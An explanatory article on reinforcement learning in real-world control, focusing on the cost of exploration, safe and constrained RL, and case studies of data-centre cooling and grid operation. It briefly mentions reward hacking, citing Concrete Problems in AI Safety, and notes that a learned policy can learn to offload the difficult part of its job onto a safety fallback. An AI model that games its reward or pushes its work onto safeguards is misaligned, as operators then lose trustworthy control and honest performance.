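# Reinforcement learning in energy, traffic control, finance and healthcare, and the cost of training it in the real environment

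## How reinforcement learning works and what its mistakes cost outside a simulator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, a program studies examples that people have labelled with the right answer, but RL has no such labels. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes RL's feedback as evaluative, meaning that a score shows how well a decision turned out but not whether it was the correct one.

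Reinforcement learning became famous through games, above all when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Proposals to use it on physical and social systems are just as old, and energy, traffic control, finance and healthcare recur in them. Li's overview has chapters on seven areas: recommender systems, computer systems, energy, finance, healthcare, robotics and transportation. The energy chapter covers data-centre cooling and the electricity grid, the finance chapter covers option pricing and the execution of share orders, and the healthcare chapter covers sepsis treatment and writing reports on medical images. The transportation chapter is about matching ride-hailing drivers to passengers, and traffic lights appear only in one line of the bibliography. Li's earlier overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is closer to the four areas above, with sections on finance, healthcare,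 the smart grid and intelligent transportation systems.

A program can lose a practice game of Go without doing any harm, but an error made while learning in energy, traffic control, finance or healthcare can damage equipment, delay or injure people, lose money or kill a patient.

### A thermostat that learns

A thermostat that runs the heating of an office building might make a decision every five minutes. At each decision it observes the state, which consists of the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the hour and the price of energy. Its possible actions are off, low and high. Five minutes later it receives a reward, a single number that could be, for example, the negative of the energy cost, minus a penalty for each degree below 20 °C in working hours. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In an ordinary thermostat, an engineer writes the policy, such as "high below 19 degrees,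 off above 21". Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns more reward.

More reward over what period? The usual target is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give a handy way to read γ: it sets an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) decisions. At γ = 0.99 the thermostat has a horizon of 100 decisions, or eight hours and twenty minutes. At γ = 0.9 the horizon shrinks to fifty minutes, and warming the building at five in the morning for people who arrive at eight would hardly pay, because their comfort three hours later counts for about 2% of its full value.

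Many RL methods estimate the return that follows each action in each state, then favour the actions with the highest estimates. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the controller's experience. If the thermostat has always fired the boiler at six, it has no data on firing it at four or seven, either of which might be better. To find out, it has to take actions that it does not currently rate highest, which RL researchers call exploration. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes the highest-rated action with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks an action at random.

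Reinforcement learning involves taking some bad actions. Exploration is most useful where the controller does not know what an action will do, and in some of those situations the action will do harm. Epsilon-greedy exploration does not distinguish harmful actions from safe ones.

### The arithmetic of exploration

A thermostat that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If 5% of them are random, it takes about 14 random actions a day. If one random action in a hundred does some harm, for instance by sending too much heat through an old valve, the thermostat does harm about once a week.

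Those percentages are illustrative, but the number of trials is realistic. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), most RL algorithms need millions of interactions to learn a usable policy. Ten million training steps are routine in a simulator. At 288 steps a day, the thermostat would need about 95 years to complete them, and in that time it would take half a million random actions and cause harm about 5,000 times.

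Training in a thousand identical buildings at once would cut the time needed to collect ten million steps to five weeks, but it would still involve about 5,000 harmful actions, all within those five weeks. To reduce the harm, engineers need algorithms that learn from fewer trials or choose their trials better. Parallel training is also often impossible because only one copy of the real system exists, as Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*.

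The calculation may also make random exploration look better than it is. A building holds its heat, so five minutes at the wrong setting barely changes the temperature, and isolated random actions teach the thermostat almost nothing about leaving the heating off all night. To learn that, it must leave the heating off for eight hours, or 96 decisions in a row. Such sustained exploration teaches more in a slow system, but it can also freeze pipes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the general point that a coherently chosen bad policy may do more damage than random actions.

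### What a trial action costs, and who pays

"Harm" in the calculation above combines several kinds of loss. The most obvious is damage caused directly by an action, such as a burst pipe, an overheated server or a collision.

Then there is money. Even a harmless trial usually does worse than the incumbent controller, the rule-based system or human practice that RL would replace, and the difference adds up. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, measure this loss as normalised regret. If learning takes K episodes (an episode is one run of the task, for the thermostat perhaps a day), R\* is the average return of the best final policy and Rᵢ the return actually earned in episode i, then

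regret = (K·R\* − ΣRᵢ) / R\*

Regret is measured here in episodes. If each day is an episode, a thermostat that averages half the best possible return over 200 days of learning has a regret of 100, so its owner has in effect lost 100 days of good control. A comparison of two algorithms that were then among the best available found that one had almost ten times the regret of the other on four simulated robot-control tasks.

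Slow data is a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester mention systems that wait anywhere from an hour to several months between decisions, and rewards that arrive months later, as in drug therapy. A controller may repeat a mistake for months before it receives the data needed to correct it.

Some damage is also irreversible. If a patient dies of a wrong dose, the learner gets one data point and cannot try again with that patient. The standard mathematics of RL often assumes that a learner can reset its environment or return to earlier states, as it can in a simulator. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, observe that this and other usual assumptions rarely hold once a system is in use.

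Finally, training RL in the real environment can harm people who never agreed to take part. A building's owner can choose to risk a month's heating bill, but a mistake can leave the tenants cold. Drivers at a junction cannot opt out of an experiment with its signals. Gazi and colleagues note that when RL deals with people directly, the risk of harming them, burdening them or driving them away limits exploration. Someone who deletes a health app in annoyance has suffered only a minor harm, but the system stops receiving their data.

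### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

Engineers worried about dangerous exploration well before there was a field called AI safety. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems concerning accidents and called it arguably the most studied of them. The other four are side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend), oversight that is impractical to give often, and situations unlike those met in training. For safe exploration, the paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

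Engineers often hard-code an override, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter gain height when it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues argued that this works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but that a controller running a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to list. They therefore reviewed more general methods. A controller might explore freely only where even the worst action is recoverable, or take only those risks from which a trusted policy could rescue it. It might start from human demonstrations, or ask a person before doing anything doubtful, though it may need to explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up. It might also learn about danger in a simulator and then act cautiously in reality. They expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures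 a complex situation perfectly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, frames the problem as respecting safety constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period. A controller can do one without the other. A thermostat may wreck three boilers before it learns a flawless policy, or it may learn under tight restrictions without doing any harm and then fail in the first hard frost. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester describe methods that add a safety layer to the controller and have learned some tasks without a single violation during training. Other methods break the limits while learning but produce a finished policy that respects them. This is acceptable in a simulator but useless for live training, where the system learns from actions taken on the real plant, road, market or patient.

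The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ, for k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy, R(π) its expected return, Cₖ(π) the expected total of some cost k, and Vₖ the limit on that cost. For the thermostat, one cost could be the hours per day in which any pipe is below freezing. A constraint lets the engineer state the limit directly. Subtracting a penalty from the reward could have a similar effect, but the engineer would have to guess the penalty's size. In 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mixed constraint satisfaction into the reward with varying weight, and found that too much weight quickly ruined performance on the task itself.

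The formula limits only an expected value. A cap of 0.1 freezing hours per day permits ten consecutive freezing hours every hundred days, which is long enough to burst a pipe, so a limit that must hold every night needs a stricter form. The formula also describes the policy that solves the problem and doesn't restrict the policies a learner tries before finding it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers those earlier policies by defining safe RL as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment.

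Real installations usually add a fallback that returns control to the previous controller when the learned policy breaks a limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on it, because a policy that has no information about the limits can learn to leave the difficult part of the job to the fallback.

### Live, from records, or in a simulator

A controller can get its experience from the real system, from records of past decisions, or from a computer model.

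Live training suits problems in which trials are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests the next edit to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers update the model every hour and a half to two hours. At that rate, ten million trials take 36 minutes, compared with 95 years for the thermostat, and a bad suggestion takes a programmer only a glance. After training on this feedback, the system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that keeps learning from the results. The algorithm brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. Before the global rollout, Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments, alternating between the old and new methods over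 time and comparing the results.

Behdin and colleagues argue from such cases that a deployed system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex to master in advance. They concede that most such systems are instead trained beforehand and frozen when deployed, a practice they call "train-then-fix". Their argument is strong where the environment changes over time and errors do little harm. But no single exploratory action could break a machine or poison a patient in either of their two commercial examples, so we learn little from them about the harm continued learning could do where such accidents are possible.

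Learning from records, or offline RL, involves no new trial actions and so avoids the losses that exploration can cause. But the records show only what the existing policy did. If the boiler always started at six, the log has no data on starting it at any other time. Logs also contain few violations of safety limits, as Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester point out, so they give a learner little information about where those limits are. Before using the new policy, someone must also estimate from the same records how well it would have performed. This step, called off-policy evaluation, gets harder the more the policy differs from past practice. In the 2020 experiments, a general-purpose algorithm learned nothing useful from records on any of the four simulated tasks, while an algorithm designed for learning from records reached a decent level on two of them.

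Trials in a simulator cost almost nothing, failures hurt nobody, and the simulator can be reset after each one. AlphaGo had a perfect simulator because the rules of Go describe the game completely, but no equivalent set of rules exists for a building. The 2019 paper maintained that many real systems have no good simulator and that some, including data-centre cooling plants, are too complex to model properly. A policy trained on an imperfect model can exploit the model's errors or fail because of them. The resulting difference between simulated and real performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

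### The obstacles of 2019 and where they stand

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester listed nine obstacles to putting RL research into real use. Seven years later, in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) discussed similar obstacles in a real installation, the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a storage tank. Controlling it is the thermostat problem on an industrial scale, and most of the nine obstacles are easy to find there.

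| Obstacle listed in 2019 | The Darmstadt heating network |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records | Not tried; the team plans it as future work |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Avoided by training in a simulator; live learning "appears feasible" but needs safe exploration |
| Large state and action spaces | Three settings for each of four components, 81 combinations, in place of continuous control |
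| Safety constraints | Fallback to the rule-based controller outside set temperatures; a minimum running time of three hours for the power units |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Three temperature sensors per storage tank; no forecasts of demand or prices |
| Rewards with several aims | A weighted sum of running costs, temperature shortfall and switching, with the old rules as the reference for the weights |
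| Policies that operators can understand | Behaviour very unlike the old rules, which may put operators off |
| Decisions in real time | One decision every 180 seconds, a slow pace for a computer |
| Delays | Savings from stored heat that show up only hours later |

At one decision every 180 seconds, ten million live training steps would have taken 57 years, so a simulator was practically necessary. The team calibrated it with measurements from the factory, and over a two-day check its totals for electricity and gas came within 6% and 5% of the real ones. In 90 simulated days, the learned policy supplied heat at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% less than the 8.8 cents under the existing rules. In three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3 for the rules, nearly 4% more, and the water fell 3.5 degrees short of the target temperature, compared with 1.1 under the rules. The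 exact figures deserve little weight because the trial was short, the two controllers started from different conditions, and this is a single plant. The reversal is harder to dismiss because the simulator was better than most projects could afford. No damage was reported, and the system ran stably with the old rules ready to take over.

The obstacles also compound. In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined mild versions of several of them, including short delays, some noise, and sensors that occasionally stick or drop out. Each on its own had left performance close to the best. Together, they cut one leading algorithm's score from 983 to 514 on a simulated walking task, and from 934 to 103 with a humanoid walker. Those scores are six years old and newer algorithms may do better, but standard benchmarks have been slow to test this. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*,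 still found that benchmarks tended towards idealised environments that were fully visible and unchanging.

Recent surveys suggest that the central difficulty has changed little. Gazi and colleagues single out two remaining problems: too little opportunity to interact with the real environment, and environments that change between deployments. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most RL research on networked physical systems, including power grids and traffic control, still takes place in simulation because real trials are expensive, need a lot of equipment and can be dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) catalogues confirmed deployments, but its only finance entry is a backtest, meaning a trial run on historical prices, and it has no healthcare entries. The survey attributes this to both fields being unable to experiment cheaply or safely on live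 decisions.

In healthcare, some RL systems do learn while in use. Gazi and colleagues cite several clinical trials from 2024 and 2025 of RL that adapts health support to the individual, in some cases by learning when to send a message to someone's phone. The harm a single bad action can do may predict where live training happens better than the field does, since a wrong dose of a drug can kill, while a badly timed message is only an annoyance.

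## Cooling data centres and large buildings

Cooling is the best-documented case of RL on live industrial equipment. The reward is easy to define (use as little energy as possible), and most large plants already have the sensors and computer-operated valves that a learned controller needs. A poor setting held for five minutes usually wastes a little electricity, but a long run of them can shut down servers, so engineers have restricted which settings a controller may try when it explores on a working plant.

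### The cooling loop

In a typical data centre, a central plant sends cold water to air-handling units on the server floor. A fan in each unit blows hot air from the servers across pipes of cold water, and the cooled air flows into the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw air. The warmed water returns to the plant, where chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers (which cool water by evaporating some of it) pass the heat to the outside air. In cold weather, some plants can stop the chillers' compressors and cool the water passively. Many large buildings use a similar loop to keep people comfortable.

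On the server floor, a controller can change the speed of each fan and the opening of each water valve. In the central plant, it can change water temperatures, flow rates and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps in use. These settings interact. For example, running the towers harder uses more power but supplies the chillers with colder water, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the amount of heat to remove and the condition of the machines.

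The existing controller usually has two layers, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026). In the lower layer, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers adjust valves and fans to hold a temperature or pressure at its target, or setpoint. They respond to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. In the upper layer, rules or a planning model choose the setpoints. RL can tune the PID controllers, replace them or choose their setpoints. Choosing setpoints is the most cautious option because the PID controllers still correct errors from moment to moment.

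The worst result of a bad action in a data centre is overheating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives the risk of overheating and server shutdowns as a reason not to train by trial and error on the live system. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite industry figures in which nearly a fifth of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million. The operator pays for the damage, and its customers lose their services. Abrupt changes to fans and valves, or frequent switching of chillers, also wear out equipment. In an ordinary building, a bad setting affects the occupants first. The most common loss is wasted energy, which the owner pays for.

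### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

In 2018, a Google team published an unusually direct test of what exploration is worth. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, took over the fans and valves of dozens of air-handling units on the floor of a large working data centre. Their controller began with almost no knowledge of the building and explored by a clipped random walk:

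u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ

u[t] is a fan speed or valve opening at step t, u_min and u_max are its permitted minimum and maximum, and Δ is the largest change allowed in one 30-second step. For example, a fan might be allowed to run at 30% to 90% of full speed, with Δ set to 5 percentage points. If the fan is at 88% and the draw is +4, the sum is 92%, which the rule clips to 90%. The team based the permitted ranges on past operation and capped the size of each change because large jumps may degrade the hardware.

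Each new setting starts from the last one, so a fan can drift well away from its usual speed and stay there for many minutes, which gives slow-changing temperatures time to respond. However, the rule limits only the fans and valves and does not limit temperatures, so its safety depends entirely on how well the engineers chose the ranges.

From the exploration data, the team fitted a linear model that predicts temperatures and air pressures from the previous five steps. The controller then used model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it searched for the cheapest sequence of settings that would keep the predicted temperatures and pressures near their targets, and carried out the first step. Three hours of exploration amount to only 360 time steps, whereas most RL algorithms need millions. This was enough data because the model was simple and the team built the layout of the floor into it,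 so that each sensor's predicted reading depended only on nearby units and similar parts of the floor shared the same parameters.

The team tested whether exploration had been necessary by training the same kind of model on three sets of data and letting each resulting controller manage the floor's cooling for about a day. They compared the controllers using a score that combines fan power and water use, where lower is better.

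| Training data | Average cost, all conditions | Average cost, temperature and pressure close to target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of deliberate exploration | 115.9 | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the existing controllers | 116.6 | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of always taking the action that currently looked best | 139.9 | 140.4 |

The week of logs held 56 times more data than the exploration run but produced a worse controller. The two controllers' overall averages are nearly equal, and the gap of about 7% appears only in the right-hand column, which excludes periods when a controller was missing its targets. That comparison is fairer because letting a room drift from its target can save energy. The controller trained on exploration data was also 3% to 11% cheaper in each of the four combinations of water temperature and server load that the team examined. Still, each controller ran for only one day,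 and the one trained on logs cooled the floor tolerably well. The result supports exploration as a way to get a better model quickly, but doesn't show that logs are useless.

### Why a steady controller leaves poor records

The logs were a problem for training because the existing controllers consistently kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A model trained on those records could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning what the fans and valves do. Where temperatures hardly moved, it could also score well by predicting no change.

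A small example shows why more of the same data would not have helped. Let x be how far a room is above its target temperature and u how far the fan is above its normal speed, and suppose that the next temperature is

x′ = ax + bu

The number b is the effect of the fan, which a controller must know to use the fan well. If the incumbent always sets u = 2x, the logs contain only cases in which x′ = (a + 2b)x. If x′ = 0.9x in those logs, then a = 1.1 and b = −0.1 (the fan cools the room) fit perfectly, but so do a = 0.9 and b = 0 (the fan does nothing). A million more records from the same incumbent could not distinguish these cases, but a few random fan speeds could, because u would no longer always equal 2x. The inputs must vary enough to reveal their effects, a requirement control engineers call persistence of excitation.

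The third controller's poor result in the table fits this explanation. It used a wider range of settings than the logs contained, but it chose each one from its current model and never acted just to gather information. Such a controller can settle on a wrong model and keep acting on it.

Lazic and colleagues also compared their explorer with the existing PID controllers. It cost more to run when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, and less in all other conditions. It cost 6% less than the PID controllers when it used the same targets, and about 9% less when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. The team said they would need longer experiments to give a precise figure.

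### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google began using a machine learning system, developed with DeepMind, to recommend settings for its cooling plants. For the first two years, operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

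In its successor, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the safety constraints and sends it to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before an action reaches the plant, the software discards options in which it has low confidence and checks the chosen one against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks it against a separate set of limits. The software monitors the constraints continuously and stays in constant contact with the plant. If it breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the machinery. The old rules remain available as a backup, and a human operator can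 override the software at any time. Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings.

Those savings in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The baseline was the plant's performance before the system took over. Such a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of a new controller from changes in weather, load or equipment, and the announcement gives no details of any correction for them.

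The same doubt applies even more strongly to the best-known figure in this field, the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported for the advisory system in 2016. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, repeat the objection that this claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. The objection is reasonable, but they credit it to Lazic and colleagues, whose paper does not make it and refers to DeepMind's work with approval. They also credit Lazic and colleagues with a 17.9% reduction in cost. That figure matches the fall in the controller's internal score, from 142.2 to 116.7, and is about twice the larger of the two savings in dollars.

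### BCOOLER: exploring behind a filter

Four years later, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gave a much fuller account of this kind of controller. It describes work by DeepMind and Google with Trane, a maker of building-management systems, including trials of a controller named BCOOLER at two sites. One was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

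BCOOLER chose new values for 12 settings every five minutes, including the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy consumption. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. An action constraint might forbid setting a chiller above 42 °F (5.6 °C), which software can enforce with certainty. An observation constraint might require the water supply to stay below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the system has to predict whether an action will satisfy it.

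For each possible action, an ensemble of ten neural networks predicted energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design, but each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Their predictions tended to differ more where data were sparse, so the spread of the predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.

At each decision, BCOOLER went through the following steps:

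1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action constraints.
2. It dropped every combination for which μ + ασ > u, where μ is the ensemble's average prediction for a constrained reading, σ the spread of the predictions, u the limit and α a safety factor, set to 1. (For a lower limit, the signs are reversed.)
3. In 95% of decisions, it took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
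4. In the other 5%, it explored. It drew one of the remaining actions at random, favouring those with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.

Suppose the supply water can be no warmer than 45 °F. An action with a predicted result of 44.5 °F and a spread of 0.3 passes the filter because the sum is 44.8. An action with a predicted result of 44.2 °F and a spread of 1.0 fails because the sum is 45.2, even though its average prediction is lower. Uncertainty therefore always makes an action less likely to pass the safety check, although it makes the controller more likely to choose that action when exploring.

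BCOOLER therefore explored about 14 times a day, as often as the imaginary thermostat in the previous section. Unlike the thermostat, which picked blindly, it chose from actions that had passed two sets of limits and looked promising. This filtering depends on accurate predictions, and Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that BCOOLER would meet the observation constraints. In practice, it met them most of the time, about as often as Trane's existing rules did. Some of the limits were so tight that the existing rules broke them too.

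Engineers also took the most consequential decisions away from the learner. To limit wear, each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could handle the cooling load for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules to set the number of chillers in use. For the same reason, the experiment excluded the order in which the chillers took turns, which could change only every few weeks.

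The existing rules were in control by default, and BCOOLER could act only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. The second problem occurred several times, when constraints contradicted one another. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

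### Live training without a simulator

BCOOLER's networks learned from stored data, but much of that data came from BCOOLER's own actions on the plant. The team retrained the networks every day on everything collected so far, and the new version then acted and explored. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration (the repeated evaluation and improvement of a policy) carried out directly on the real system. They had no simulator accurate enough to train in. Some later accounts describe BCOOLER as purely offline RL, perhaps because its networks learn from stored data, but this description leaves out its exploration on the plant.

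They did have nearly a year of logs from the old rules, but ran into the same problem as Lazic and colleagues. The rules were deterministic and many settings never changed, so the first networks predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone, without using the actions. Their average error was low, but their predictions couldn't be used to choose an action.

Ordinary accuracy scores could not reveal this fault, so the team wrote tests based on what cooling engineers know. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. A test changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction by about the right amount. Giving the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs helped, but they still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy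 use. The team then discarded the logs from the old rules and trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, though there was about a tenth as much of it. They had no time to test the effect of this change separately. The controlled evidence for making it comes from the earlier Google experiment, and the BCOOLER engineers reached the same conclusion at a second plant.

For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days. This was a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison because both had similar weather and mixes of weekdays and weekends. The analysts left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These figures include any extra energy used by its exploratory actions during the test. The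 team had also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

The savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little left to optimise. Both trials took place between seasons, so savings over a whole year in a hot climate could be lower.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for a sensor error, which would have been hard to do in a simulator. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set it to 47 °F. A simulator with perfectly calibrated sensors would not have contained this error.

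It is unclear how far this describes Google's own data centres. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one used there, with more actions and constraints. However, Gamble and Gao mention discarding uncertain actions but not occasionally seeking them out.

### Learning from records alone

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of offline RL in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, with no simulator and no exploration. The policy set the fan speeds and valve openings of the rooms' cooling units. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, about 320,000 samples in all, but the settings in them varied little, which ought to make it hard for offline RL to learn from them.

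The team used knowledge of physics to compensate for the lack of variety in the records. They built a map of the room into the model, so it started with information about which cooling units affect which sensors. They also trained one network to predict how conditions change over a time step and another to predict the same change in reverse, with a penalty when the two predictions failed to cancel out. This consistency check rules out many models that fit the records but behave erratically outside the conditions they cover. The team then trained the policy to maximise expected reward, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions or from the consistency condition.

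A policy trained offline takes no trial actions during training, so its first day of use is its first test on real equipment. The operator at first let the policy control only four cooling units in each room and left the rest to their PID controllers. When that worked, the team moved to six units and then to all ten or eleven. Over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, the team recorded no breach of the temperature limits.

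The reported savings of 14% to 21% are reductions in the energy used by the cooling units on the server floor relative to the energy used by the servers. They don't include the chillers and towers that supply the cold water. The cooling units drew about 5 kW less in one room and 7 kW less in the other, while the servers in each room drew around 600 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the cooling work to the central plant, but the team checked and found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed stable.

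The highest figures also come from short runs. In a six-day run in September, the policy controlled six units in each room and saved 16% in both. When it controlled every unit, it saved 21% in one room and 20% in the other, but those runs lasted only one day and a little over two days. The baseline for all these figures was two periods of about seven hours in May. Two consecutive two-week runs in one room are more convincing. The policy, controlling four units, used less energy than the PID controllers at every level of server load. Zhan and colleagues also note that they tested only one commercial site, and that their method discourages high temperatures with a penalty in the reward, which may not be enough in unusual conditions.

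Trying rival algorithms in the commercial rooms was too risky, so the team compared them on a small test installation with 22 servers. Two of the rival algorithms, trained on the same records, were poor at keeping the cold aisle below its temperature limit. Training on existing records poses no risk to the servers, but the resulting algorithm can still overheat them once it controls the cooling.

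### Digital twins

Other teams train or test their controllers in a digital twin, a computer model that engineers calibrate, and sometimes continually update, with measurements from a particular plant. In the DCVerse system of Zhang and colleagues, several RL algorithms learn in the twin, producing a set of policies. When the plant needs a new setting, the system simulates the actions these policies propose in the twin, changes any unsafe action to the nearest safe one and picks the best. A human expert may review the choice before it goes to the plant.

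The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 4.09% in a case study on a real data centre's cooling system, but the team measured those savings in the digital twin. The twin was carefully built, and its predictions of total cooling power differed from measurements by 1.9% on average. However, those measurements came from the plant's normal operation, and a new policy saves energy by using settings that are unusual there. The average error is also almost half the claimed saving, so there is room for doubt until someone repeats the test on the plant.

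Jadhav and Liu built a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, from 47,186 records covering all of 2023. They used conventional optimisation instead of RL. In the model, adjusting water flow alone saved 20.4% of energy, and adjusting both flow and water temperature saved 30.1%. When they limited how fast the machinery could change, the saving was still 27.8%. Frontier's pumps ran at one fixed speed in winter and another in summer, and moved on average 2.9 times as much water as was necessary according to the model. When the existing controller is this crude, large savings may be possible without any learning. A percentage saving for an RL controller is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the old controller was.

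The best recent evidence comparing simulation with a real plant comes from heating. In the network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, the learned policy performed better than the old rules in simulation but worse on the real plant. When Lademann and colleagues fitted the simulator to measurements before the trial, several parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements. The policy also kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, and left one of the two combined heat and power units off the whole time. This steadied the system but did not exploit changes in the price of electricity, a main reason for having the tank. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the absence of forecasts and a reward that gave too little weight to long-term costs. A more accurate simulator would not have corrected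 these faults, because they lay in how the problem was set up.

### How much has reached a real building

The trials on live plants are exceptions. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. These counts are approximate because one person classified each study from its abstract, and an abstract can make a simulated result look like a real one, as DCVerse's does. Ullah and colleagues also cite an earlier review of RL in building climate control, in which fewer than a quarter of studies had reached a real building. Many of the trials in real buildings are small. Examples listed by Luo and colleagues in 2022 included a single room, one floor of an office building, and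 the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

None of the 28 studies counted the water a plant withdraws. Cooling towers work by evaporation, so a controller rewarded only for saving electricity could use more water without being penalised. In a dry region, this would leave less water for neighbours who share the supply.

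## Operating an electricity transmission grid

Engineers have let controllers explore on working cooling plants, within limits, but they rule this out on a transmission grid because one bad trial action could start a blackout. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), a white paper for the field's main competition series, states that a policy learning by trial and error cannot interact with the physical network during training. Researchers therefore train policies in simulators.

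### What grid operators do

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar farms to the places that use it. A transmission system operator, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands, runs it from a control room. A line overheats if it carries too much power, and it disconnects automatically if it stays overloaded for too long.

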